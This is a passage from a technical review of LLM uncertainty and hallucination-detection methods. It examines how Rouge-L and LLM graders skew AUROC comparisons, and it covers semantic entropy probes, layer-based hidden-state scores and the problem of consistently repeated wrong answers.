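The main experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the grader. Two models answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without a supporting passage. The researchers sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1.0 and graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. The two graders were Rouge-L with a threshold of 0.3, and GPT-4o-mini with refusals counted as wrong.

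The last two rows of this table are baselines that use nothing but length. The figures are AUROC, averaged over the three datasets:

| Score | Llama, Rouge-L | Llama, LLM grader | Mistral, Rouge-L | Mistral, LLM grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
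| Length of the graded answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of the ten answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

An answer's length predicts whether Rouge-L will mark it wrong better than any detector does. With the LLM grader, EigenScore beats the average length of the ten answers it uses by only 0.006 on Llama and 0.011 on Mistral, which hardly justifies reading hidden states. Semantic entropy beats the same average length by 0.080 and 0.067.

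(The paper's headline figures make the drops look larger than they are. EigenScore's fall from 0.873 to 0.669 for Mistral on NQ-Open is 23% of the original score, but the paper divides by the lower score and reports 30.4%.)

Rouge-L was especially unreliable for Mistral. On NQ-Open, Rouge-L accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0% of them, so at least four fifths of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted must have failed the Rouge-L threshold. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the models often gave longer ones.

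The researchers then repeated the experiment with five solved examples in the prompt, to encourage short answers. This reduced the drop in EigenScore's average AUROC from 0.077 to about 0.015 on Llama, and from 0.161 to 0.066 on Mistral. On both models, semantic entropy still scored below EigenScore with Rouge-L and above it with GPT-4o-mini. On Mistral, average length now scored 0.019 higher than EigenScore with GPT-4o-mini.

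Answer length does help predict errors, as its AUROC stays near 0.64 when GPT-4o-mini grades the answers. The researchers suggest that models elaborate when they don't know the answer, or that one early mistake leads to others. A score that correlates with length can therefore detect some real errors, but counting words would detect many of the same ones.

Santilli and colleagues got less favourable results for answer length as a measure of uncertainty. They compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders, with four models and four datasets. Length baselines were competitive when the grader used word overlap or sentence vectors, but ranked last with LLM graders. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably made answer lengths more uniform and therefore less informative. They also compared length with a different set of methods.

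These results cast doubt on earlier comparisons that used Rouge-L, such as the near-tie between hidden-state scores and semantic entropy that Wang and colleagues reported. Semantic entropy might come out ahead if an LLM graded the same answers. The 2026 comparisons by Hoche and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used LLM graders, so this bias should affect them much less.

### Stricter thresholds in INSIDE

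Chen and colleagues tested how much their own results depended on the grader, using LLaMA-7B on CoQA:

| Grader | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | EigenScore's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L above 0.3 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.006 |
| Rouge-L above 0.5 | 0.808 | 0.778 | 0.030 |
| Rouge-L above 0.7 | 0.835 | 0.793 | 0.042 |
| Sentence similarity above 0.7 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.031 |
| Sentence similarity above 0.8 | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.033 |
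| Sentence similarity above 0.9 | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.056 |
| Exact match | 0.830 | 0.761 | 0.069 |

EigenScore beats lexical similarity in every row, but the size of its lead depends on how correctness is judged. The lead almost disappears at a Rouge-L threshold of 0.3, and with exact match it is more than ten times as large as at that threshold.

Chen and colleagues conclude that detection works better when the standard of correctness is rigorous. But a high Rouge-L threshold is mostly strict about wording. An answer that contains the whole reference can be almost six times as long as the reference and still pass at a threshold of 0.3, but it must be less than twice as long to pass at 0.7. Exact match allows no extra words.

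A score that depends on wording would benefit from this. When a question has one standard short answer, the model is likely to repeat it word for word, which gives a low EigenScore, and the repeated answer is also likely to match the reference. If the model phrases the same fact in several ways, EigenScore rises and a strict grader is more likely to reject the graded answer. The growing lead is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because lenient thresholds also accept more wrong answers, and the lead may have grown because raising the thresholds removed real grading errors. Having an LLM grade the same answers would help settle the question.

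### When the grader and the second model make the same mistakes

Factors other than length can also affect both the grader and the uncertainty score. Suppose the same NLI model serves as both second model and grader, and often fails to recognize that a full sentence agrees with a one-word answer. It then splits equivalent answers into separate groups, which raises the uncertainty score, and marks a correct full-sentence answer wrong when the reference is one word. The two mistakes tend to occur on the same questions, so the high uncertainty appears to have correctly flagged a wrong answer.

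Different models of the same kind can also have this problem if they fail on the same sort of text. For example, a sentence encoder that compares the answers may share weaknesses with the one that grades them. Word overlap can also be used both to compare answers and to grade them.

INSIDE's main results allow a rough check of whether a method scores higher when the grader uses the same formula. Lexical similarity compares answers with Rouge-L, and one of the two graders also used Rouge-L. Lexical similarity had a higher AUROC with that grader than with the sentence-similarity grader in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.020 on average. EigenScore's average AUROC changed by only 0.001. But length-normalized entropy, which doesn't measure word overlap, also gained 0.016, so the shared formula can't fully explain lexical similarity's gain.

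LLM graders could favour semantic entropy in the same way, since both judge whether two texts have the same meaning. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model for both could inflate a method's AUROC, but they argue that LLM graders make relatively few mistakes. They had four people rate each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The graders that agreed best with people were a prompted 72-billion-parameter model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, followed by Rouge-L recall. Sentence similarity and the usual version of Rouge-L depended heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

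*The Illusion of Progress* also compares both graders with three human raters on 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for Rouge-L. Each grader flagged about 96% of the answers that people judged wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of Rouge-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's.

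The researchers chose the 200 answers to study conflicts between the two graders, so the sample isn't typical, and Rouge-L's agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher. The description of the sample doesn't fit the results. If the graders had disagreed on every answer, only one of them could have caught any given error, and they couldn't both have caught 96% of the errors.

A grader that makes fewer mistakes can introduce less bias. In the earlier example with 100 short and 100 long answers, suppose the grader wrongly rejects only five of the 100 right answers, all of them long. The AUROC of length then rises from 0.5 to 0.525 instead of 0.83. That increase of 0.025 is too small to explain semantic entropy's lead over EigenScore under GPT-4o-mini, but it is larger than many of the differences between spread scores.

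Human labels can also be wrong. Santilli and colleagues told raters to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. If the reference is wrong or out of date, raters who follow this instruction will repeat its error.

### Several graders, or none

A single LLM grader can be unreliable, even if LLM graders are the best automatic option for short answers. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, point out that a grader's correctness labels can change with the model, the prompt or a second run of the same prompt. They found that with one LLM grader, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04. Two methods evaluated on the same labels share part of this variation, so a gap between them smaller than 0.04 can still be real, but a single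 set of labels is weak evidence for it.

They also compared LLM graders with word-overlap scores, including Rouge and BLEU, a measure from machine translation. The two types of grading gave different results for which answers were right. On CoQA and SQuAD, they also produced different rankings of the uncertainty methods.

To show how much room this leaves for favourable reporting, the team picked the grader that made each method look best. The table gives the share of question-answering tests in which a method ranked among the top three:

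| Method | Average of several LLM graders | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| EigenScore | 13% | 25% |
| Semantic entropy, without length normalization | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

A researcher could make almost any of these methods look better by choosing the right grader. The two versions of semantic entropy are far apart in the first column, so the details of a method matter too. Even with the averaged LLM graders, answer length reached the top three more often than EigenScore.

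Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for several LLM graders and prompts, then averaging the results. Averaging over four graders roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for a certain style of answer.

They also recommend adding tasks that need no approximate grader. A program can run unit tests on generated code, or check whether a text meets fixed constraints on its form. LLM graders had difficulty reproducing the rankings from these exact checks on the constrained texts, because a valid text can differ completely from the reference. Only the largest models with an adapted prompt came close.

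EigenScore did well on code generation, where an answer counted as right if it passed unit tests. Li and colleagues also found it strong on code with one of their models. These results are better evidence for EigenScore than its results with Rouge-L, because an answer's wording doesn't affect whether it passes unit tests. Longer programs may still fail more often, so EigenScore should be compared with program length here too.

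## Can hidden states reveal uncertainty without repeated sampling?

Every method that compares sampled answers uses most of its computation to generate them. A probe can avoid most of this computation by predicting whether sampled answers would disagree, using only the hidden state of one answer or of the question alone. Such probes need training and detect errors less accurately than full semantic entropy. Several other methods, some of which need no training, examine a single answer's hidden states across the model's layers, but their results vary widely between models and tasks.

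### Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

The question and the model's weights together fix the probability of every possible answer. They therefore also fix the semantic entropy before the model has written a word. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether a simple classifier can read this quantity from a hidden state. They build the probe in four steps:

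1. The model answers a training question once with greedy decoding, and the researchers store the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1. A second model groups these answers by meaning, which gives the discrete semantic entropy.
3. A threshold γ divides the training questions into those with high entropy and those with low entropy.
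4. Logistic regression learns to predict the high or low label from the stored hidden state *h*.

The threshold is the one that makes each group as uniform as possible, where *H̄* is a group's average entropy:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. With a threshold between 0.33 and 1.2, the squared differences from each group's mean add up to 0.25. Moving one question into the other group raises that total above 1. In the experiments, splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well as choosing the threshold that minimizes this total.

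The finished probe consists of one weight per feature and a constant:

$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

At run time, the probe needs neither the ten samples nor the second model that semantic entropy requires. Training it on 2,000 questions takes as many sampled answers as running semantic entropy on them, so the probe saves computation overall only after about 2,000 uses. It also needs no reference answers.

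Kossen and colleagues tried two token positions, the last token of the answer before the end marker and the last token of the question. The second position makes a prediction possible before the model generates anything.

### How well the probes work

The experiments used TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Four models gave short answers of about 15 characters, and two 70-billion-parameter models answered in sentences of about 100 characters. For short answers, the probes predicted the high or low label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes on later layers generally did better. Probes on the question's last token did only slightly worse than probes on the answer.

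Part of the probe's success may come from recognizing the type of question. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy. With Llama-2-7B, the AUROC on BioASQ was very high even in early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe was picking out these questions.

They also tested whether the probe's prediction changes when the model's uncertainty does. When they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. (Elsewhere the paper reports 65% accuracy for this model on TriviaQA without passages, so the prompts probably differed.) The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without passages. This is better evidence than the AUROC alone because the questions stayed the same.

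The more important test is whether the probe detects wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues compared it with a correctness probe, the same kind of classifier trained on right-or-wrong labels. On datasets that both probes had trained on, they performed about equally, with average differences between −0.020 and +0.028 depending on the model. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probe did better with every model:

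| Model and answer type | Layers used by the semantic entropy probe | Layers used by the correctness probe | AUROC lead of the semantic entropy probe on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 28–32 of 32 | 12–16 | 0.105 |
| Phi-3-mini, short | 21–25 of 32 | 25–29 | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 28–32 of 32 | 18–22 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 76–80 of 80 | 75–79 | 0.079 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentences | 74–78 of 80 | 76–80 | 0.022 |
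| Llama-3-70B, sentences | 76–80 of 80 | 31–35 | 0.062 |

The transfer test was demanding because each probe trained on one dataset and had to work on the other three. Each probe used the concatenated vectors of five neighbouring layers, so for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model it had 20,480 features but only 2,000 training questions. A linear classifier with so many more features than examples can fit almost any labels, so it can easily learn patterns that exist in only one dataset.

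On new datasets, full semantic entropy and the other methods that use ten samples still detected errors better than the probes. The probe is therefore an approximation, useful mainly when generating ten more answers would take too much compute.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for why entropy probes transfer better than correctness probes. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it and on noisy grading. Consistent with this, the hidden states predicted the entropy label more accurately than they predicted correctness. The second is that correctness probes learn shortcuts, such as which subjects the model handles badly in one dataset. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

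### What the probe inherits from the second model

The probe runs without the second model but still depends on its judgments, which produced the training labels. For short answers, the second model was DeBERTa, the kind of NLI model that can fail to match a bare name with a full sentence containing it. If DeBERTa separates equivalent answers whenever their wording varies, the entropy labels partly measure how much the language model varies its phrasing. The probe can learn to predict this variation from the form of the question. Its AUROC against the entropy labels would remain high, because that score measures only how well the probe predicts the labels.

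As with grading errors, random mistakes in the labels do less damage than systematic ones. The probe can't learn mistakes that are unrelated to the hidden states, so with enough data it could be more accurate than its labels.

The short-answer tests could hide systematic mistakes linked to answer length, because their grading score, SQuAD F1, measures word overlap and penalizes extra words. This is less of a problem for the full-sentence results, where GPT-3.5 compared the sampled answers and GPT-4 or GPT-4o graded them. A direct test would be to train two probes on the same answers, one with labels from an NLI model and one with labels from a better comparison step, and see which detects more errors, but Kossen and colleagues didn't do this.

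The probe also shares a limitation of semantic entropy. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the training label is "low".

### Probes trained on correctness

Probes that predict correctness directly are older. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier, now usually called SAPLMA, that uses the last token's hidden state to predict whether a statement is true. The 2024 *Nature* study of semantic entropy used a simple version of the same idea, a logistic regression.

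Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, generalized the approach from true-or-false labels to any measure of answer quality. A function *s* compares the answer *y* with the reference answer and gives a score between 0 and 1, and the trained model *g* has to predict that score without the reference:

$$g(x,y) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[s(y, y_{\text{true}}) \mid x, y\big]$$

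The white-box version uses the generating model's hidden states, token probabilities and entropies. The gray-box version omits the hidden states. The black-box version runs the finished question and answer through an open "tool" model and uses that model's hidden states as features. It has no access to the generating model's uncertainty, so its estimate of whether the answer is right depends on what the tool model has learned, which may be more or less than the generating model has.

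Liu and colleagues describe their supervised approach as an upper bound on what unsupervised methods can achieve. That would hold for a perfect predictor with all the information those methods use. But a probe trained on limited data is imperfect, and it has no access to the other sampled answers that semantic entropy uses.

Correctness probes can become much less accurate on new data. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of Ministral-8B with one dataset and tested them on others, ranging from trivia to mathematics. The average AUROC fell by 0.217, to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. In the same paper, token entropy and semantic entropy, which need no training, averaged 0.644 and 0.663 on the same seven datasets. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report that their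 probes transfer robustly. How well a probe transfers probably depends on how much the new questions differ from the ones it was trained on, which a developer often can't know in advance.

When the training and test questions do match, correctness labels are a real advantage. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, compared a correctness-trained estimator with semantic entropy probes on agents, systems in which a language model works through several steps and each step builds on earlier results. Their estimator keeps a probability distribution *q* over several levels of risk and updates it at every step *t*:

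$$q_t \propto (q_{t-1}T_t)\odot o_t$$

A learned matrix *T<sub>t</sub>* carries the earlier estimate forward, and a learned vector *o<sub>t</sub>* raises or lowers the weight on each risk level according to the current hidden states and generation statistics. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. After the last step, the average risk level under *q* is the predicted chance of an error.

Shi and colleagues tested their estimator on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA with Qwen3-8B. Each setting used 512 questions for training, 128 for development and 1,024 for testing. The estimator had the highest AUROC in all three settings, ahead of semantic entropy, semantic entropy probes and several token-probability scores. But its training and test questions came from the same dataset, so the comparison didn't cover new datasets, where semantic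 entropy probes have their main advantage. The estimator also used the whole sequence of steps, so the results don't show whether the correctness labels or this extra information made the difference.

### Following one answer through the layers

Other methods look for signs of uncertainty in how a hidden state changes from layer to layer. Chain-of-Embedding (Wang and co-authors, 2024, a different paper from the one on effective rank) averages the answer's token vectors at each layer, then measures the length of the change between neighbouring layers and the angle between their vectors. Wang and co-authors found that right answers tended to have larger changes and smaller angles, and they combined the two measurements into a score that needs no training and only one answer. The score has two versions, CoE-R and CoE-C, which combine the average length and average angle differently.

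The score assumes that the same relationship holds for every model and task, but it didn't in tests by Srey and colleagues. On the science questions of SciQ, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.654 with Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 with Llama-3.1-8B, so with the larger model it usually ranked wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. When the researchers trained a logistic regression on the same two features, the AUROC was consistently higher. This suggests that the features contain some information about errors, but the fixed formula sometimes gets the direction of the relationship wrong.

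Averages over steps also lose the shape of the path. Srey and colleagues plotted two pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer, whose CoE-C scores were identical even though their paths through the layers looked clearly different. A toy case shows how this can happen. Take vectors of length 1 in a plane, and let each number be the vector's direction at one layer, in degrees:

| Path | Directions at six layers | Length of every step | Angle of every step | Circular variance |
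|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out and back | 0, 30, 60, 90, 60, 30 | 0.52 | 30° | 0.120 |
| Back and forth | 0, 30, 0, 30, 0, 30 | 0.52 | 30° | 0.034 |

Both paths have the same start, end, step lengths and step angles, so any score computed from these quantities is the same for both. But the first path covers three times the range of the second. Srey and colleagues instead use the measure in the last column, which distinguishes the two paths.

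### Sequential internal dispersion

The method that Srey and colleagues propose in reply, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), starts from a looser assumption, that uncertainty has *some* connection with how widely a token's vectors spread across the layers. A trained model then learns what the connection is. For each token *t*, the method computes three numbers. One is the token entropy. The other two measure spread across layers 0 to *L*, where *ĥ* is a hidden state scaled to length 1 and Σ<sub>t</sub> is the covariance of the token's vectors across layers:

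$$v_t = \log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I), \qquad c_t = 1-\Big\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\hat h_t^{\,l}\Big\rVert$$

The first number is a log-determinant like EigenScore's. But *v<sub>t</sub>* measures the spread of one token over all layers, whereas EigenScore measures the spread of several answers at one layer, and *v<sub>t</sub>* doesn't compare meanings. The second number, the circular variance, is 0 if the vectors at all layers point the same way and approaches 1 if their directions cancel out.

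SIVR adds the hidden states, compressed to their ten main components, and passes the whole sequence of tokens to a small transformer trained on right-or-wrong labels. Keeping the sequence can help locate an error. For example, when an answer wrongly places Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, in Portugal, the log-determinant rises sharply at the word "Portugal". Averaging over all tokens would hide that rise.

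These are the average AUROC values over the paper's fact-checking and question-answering datasets:

| Method | Trained on correctness labels? | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-R | No | 0.542 | 0.472 |
| CoE-C | No | 0.613 | 0.572 |
| Token entropy | No | 0.676 | 0.670 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| SIVR | Yes | 0.795 | 0.809 |

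Both versions of Chain-of-Embedding did worse than token entropy, which also needs only one answer. The trained methods did best, but in this table they were tested on the kinds of questions they had been trained on. Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, SIVR scored only 0.509 with Llama-3.2-3B.

With Ministral-8B, the three numbers per token had an average AUROC of 0.763 without the hidden states, about the same as the full hidden states (0.755). They also transferred better:

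| Features | Average loss on new datasets | AUROC on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.217 | 0.494 |
| Three numbers per token | 0.122 | 0.606 |
| Full SIVR | 0.147 | 0.587 |

Adding the ten hidden-state components improves SIVR on familiar data but weakens it on new data. Srey and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain more task-specific information, which a classifier can easily overfit. Even the best result is below the averages for untrained token entropy and semantic entropy on the same datasets. Without labelled questions similar to those expected in use, a developer would do better with an untrained score.

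### Two sampling-free methods from AAAI

Two papers from the AI conference AAAI report methods that match or beat semantic entropy using a single answer. The later one, *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), measures the cosine similarity *s*<sup>(*l*)</sup> between each token's hidden state at layer *l* and its hidden state at the final layer *L*. The researchers observed that hidden states settle early for tokens the model is confident about, but fluctuate and converge slowly for uncertain ones.

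The method finds the layer τ where the smoothed similarity curve bends most sharply, and computes two confidence scores from the curve:

$$\text{stability} = 1-\operatorname{Var}\big(s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(\tau)}\big), \qquad \text{convergence} = \frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{l=\tau+1}^{L}\big(s^{(l)}-s^{(l-1)}\big)$$

It gives both equal weight and combines the tokens using attention weights from one attention head. The method needs no correctness labels, but it uses a sample dataset to choose the head.

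Bu and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on CoQA, NewsQA, SQuAD and NQ, using 1,000 questions from each. Their method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 24 pairings of model and dataset, by 0.048 on average. With Llama-8B on NQ, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.751 for semantic entropy. It also did better on arithmetic problems and translation. On some datasets, the running time with Qwen-7B fell from about 25 hours to one, but the baseline generated only about five answers per question, so much of the difference came from other overhead in its script.

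The formula for convergence doesn't quite fit the explanation. The differences in the sum cancel in pairs, and the similarity at the final layer is always 1, so the formula simplifies to

$$\text{convergence} = \frac{1-s^{(\tau)}}{L-\tau}$$

The path after layer τ does not affect the score. In a 32-layer model with τ = 20, a token whose similarity is 0.9 at layer 20 scores 0.008, and one whose similarity is 0.4 scores 0.05. The token that has nearly settled therefore gets the lower confidence, although the method's premise is that confident tokens settle early.

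The paper's tests of each component raise further doubts. With Qwen-7B on CoQA, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.511 and convergence alone 0.474, but together they reached 0.767. Two scores that hardly differ between right and wrong answers can combine into a good predictor only in unusual cases, such as when their random variation almost exactly cancels. The attention weights don't explain the improvement, because a plain average over tokens still reached 0.745. The paper gives no other explanation, so the results need independent confirmation.

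*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier method, which imitates repeated sampling within one pass through the model. A token's vectors are often similar across the middle and upper layers, so the method mixes them in random proportions many times and passes each mixture to the output layer. If the predictions for the next token vary, the method treats the token as uncertain. A trained sequence model then combines the tokens' uncertainty scores into one score for the whole answer.

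These AUROC values are averages over eight models:

| Dataset | FLUE | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.767 |
| NQ | 0.775 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | 0.800 | 0.754 |
| BioASQ | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| SVAMP | 0.770 | 0.869 |

FLUE did better on three datasets, but semantic entropy scored slightly higher overall (0.802 compared with 0.792). FLUE was also much less stable. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, the most recent model in the table, it averaged 0.635 over the five datasets, compared with 0.805 for semantic entropy. Gao and colleagues assume that the layers they mix are nearly interchangeable, which may be truer of some models than others.

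### Where uncertainty appears inside the model

The layer-based methods read different parts of the computation, so it matters how much information about errors each part contains. Liang and colleagues distinguish four stages: the updates that attention heads and feed-forward networks add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the possible answers. Each stage is computed from the one before and loses some information. For example, the hidden state is a sum of updates, and many sets of updates have the same sum.

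To measure the loss, they trained probes to predict correctness from increasingly large sets of features. The first set describes the meanings of the greedy answer and twenty samples. Each later set adds features from one earlier stage of the computation. These AUROC values are averages over two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Features given to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
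| Meanings of the sampled answers | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| The above and token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| The above and hidden states | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| The above and separate updates | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

Hidden states added at most 0.017 on average once the probe had the samples and token probabilities. The largest gain for a single model was 0.036, with the instruction-tuned Qwen model on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that vary in popularity. Reading hidden states is therefore usually of little benefit to someone who has already drawn the samples. These figures don't show how well hidden states would do alone, because every row includes the twenty samples.

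Liang and colleagues also divided the final hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token scores and a part that barely affects them. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but adding it to the first part hardly improved the prediction. Much of the information a probe can use to predict errors is therefore in both parts.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) locates uncertainty more precisely, by token and by type. The researchers study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They define four types of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. For each, they collect words that express doubt and words that express certainty.

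The next step is to find the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to each word. An averaged matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer. Applied in reverse, it turns a word's direction in the output layer into a direction at an earlier layer. The researchers average the directions for the doubt words, subtract the average for the certainty words, and make the four resulting directions perpendicular to each other. These directions form the columns of a matrix *U*. Projecting a token's hidden state *h* onto them gives four coordinates, one for each type of uncertainty:

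$$a = U^{\top}\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A map of these coordinates over the whole chain of reasoning shows where each type of uncertainty rises and falls. For a single score, the method takes the coordinates at the marker that ends the reasoning, scales them to a total length of 1, and converts them into a number *A* that grows as they become more positive:

$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\log^2\!\left(1+e^{\,2a_c/\lVert a\rVert}\right)}$$

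The final score is *A* multiplied by the average token entropy over the reasoning. It requires one generation and no correctness labels.

Braun and colleagues report that the score beat established baselines with three reasoning models on four benchmarks, and transferred more reliably than supervised methods. The lead remained when they controlled for reasoning length, which matters because wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning. They also changed the hidden states along the four directions, which made the models hesitate and lose confidence even on easy questions. This is stronger evidence that the directions influence the models' behaviour than a correlation would be.

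The formula limits how much the new directions can contribute to the score. *A* always lies between about 0.63 and 2.63, so it can change the result by a factor of about four at most, while the average entropy can vary much more. Scaling the coordinates to length 1 also discards their overall magnitude, so a hidden state with very little uncertainty can get the same *A* as one with a great deal if the four types are present in the same proportions.

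## What happens when the model gives the same wrong answer every time?

LLaMA-7B's ten identical answers about the Holy Roman Empire ("electors") were right, and its ten identical answers about the Stanley Cup ("the detroit red wings") were wrong. Chen and colleagues list five scores for both questions, and none of them separates the two:

| Score | Electors (right) | Red Wings (wrong) | Suspected hallucination if |
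|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.361 | 0.366 | above 0.535 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.027 | 0.025 | above 0.153 |
| Lexical similarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | below 0.489 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 0.0 | 0.0 | above 0.168 |
| EigenScore | −2.63 | −2.63 | above −1.74 |

No measure of disagreement could do better, because any sound comparison step must treat ten identical texts as agreeing, whether it uses an NLI model, a sentence encoder or hidden states. Making this step more accurate doesn't help. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained also correctly groups identical wrong answers together.

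Some errors look consistent only because of the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2. At temperature 1, ten samples all show the wrong answer 11% of the time. Temperature 0.5, the setting in *INSIDE*, raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.94, and ten samples then all show it 55% of the time. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* argues that fixed temperatures give badly calibrated confidence in an answer's meaning, and fits a single temperature instead. Drawing more samples or raising the temperature can reveal an alternative that the model already gives some probability, but can't help if the model gives the right answer almost none.

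### How common are consistent errors?

Repeated wrong answers are common in recent models, although the best available figures probably overstate the problem. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question at temperature 1. The share of wrongly answered questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

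Semantic entropy is zero in all these cases, which limits its AUROC. If a share *s* of the wrong answers score zero, the best possible result is for all right answers to score zero too. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The limit is 0.81 for *s* = 0.39 and 0.505, barely better than guessing, for *s* = 0.99. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored 0.623 on AmbigQA and 0.492 on the financial summaries.

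But answers in the same group can still contradict each other. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the cosine similarity of their sentence-encoder vectors, with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95. Contradictory sentences can score above 0.9 when only the key fact differs, and the financial summaries were written to contain similar names and nearby figures. Some of the 99% may therefore be conflicting answers that the encoder failed to separate.

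The results with von Neumann entropy support this. It uses the same similarities but doesn't divide the answers into groups. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on a task of reading amounts from handwritten cheques, where semantic entropy scored exactly 0.500. Answers within the same group must have differed, either in their figures or only in their wording. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 and 0.581 on these tasks, so these differences weren't always informative.

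### Does feature clipping help?

Chen and colleagues proposed feature clipping to address consistent errors. They suspected that extreme values in the hidden states make the model overconfident, and similar clipping had already reduced overconfidence in classifiers given unfamiliar inputs.

The limits for each feature cut off the top and bottom 0.2% of a running bank of token vectors. While the model generates its answers, clipping moves any value *h* outside these limits to the nearest one:

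$$\text{FC}(h) = \min\big(\max(h,\, h_{\min}),\, h_{\max}\big)$$

If extreme values do make the model repeat a wrong answer, clipping should make it produce alternatives, and EigenScore should then rise.

The gains in AUROC were small, at most 0.018 for any method. For EigenScore with LLaMA-7B, they also depended on the source of the limits:

| Source of the limits | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.793 | 0.759 |
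| The current question only | 0.781 | 0.748 |
| A batch of questions, computed in advance | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Running bank | 0.804 | 0.765 |

On NQ, two of the three ways of setting the limits did worse than no clipping at all.

An improvement in AUROC doesn't show that clipping exposes consistent errors, because it may also break up consistent right answers. *INSIDE* gives three examples of repeated answers before and after clipping, all of which the grader had marked wrong:

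| Question | Reference answer | Repeated answer | EigenScore before | EigenScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
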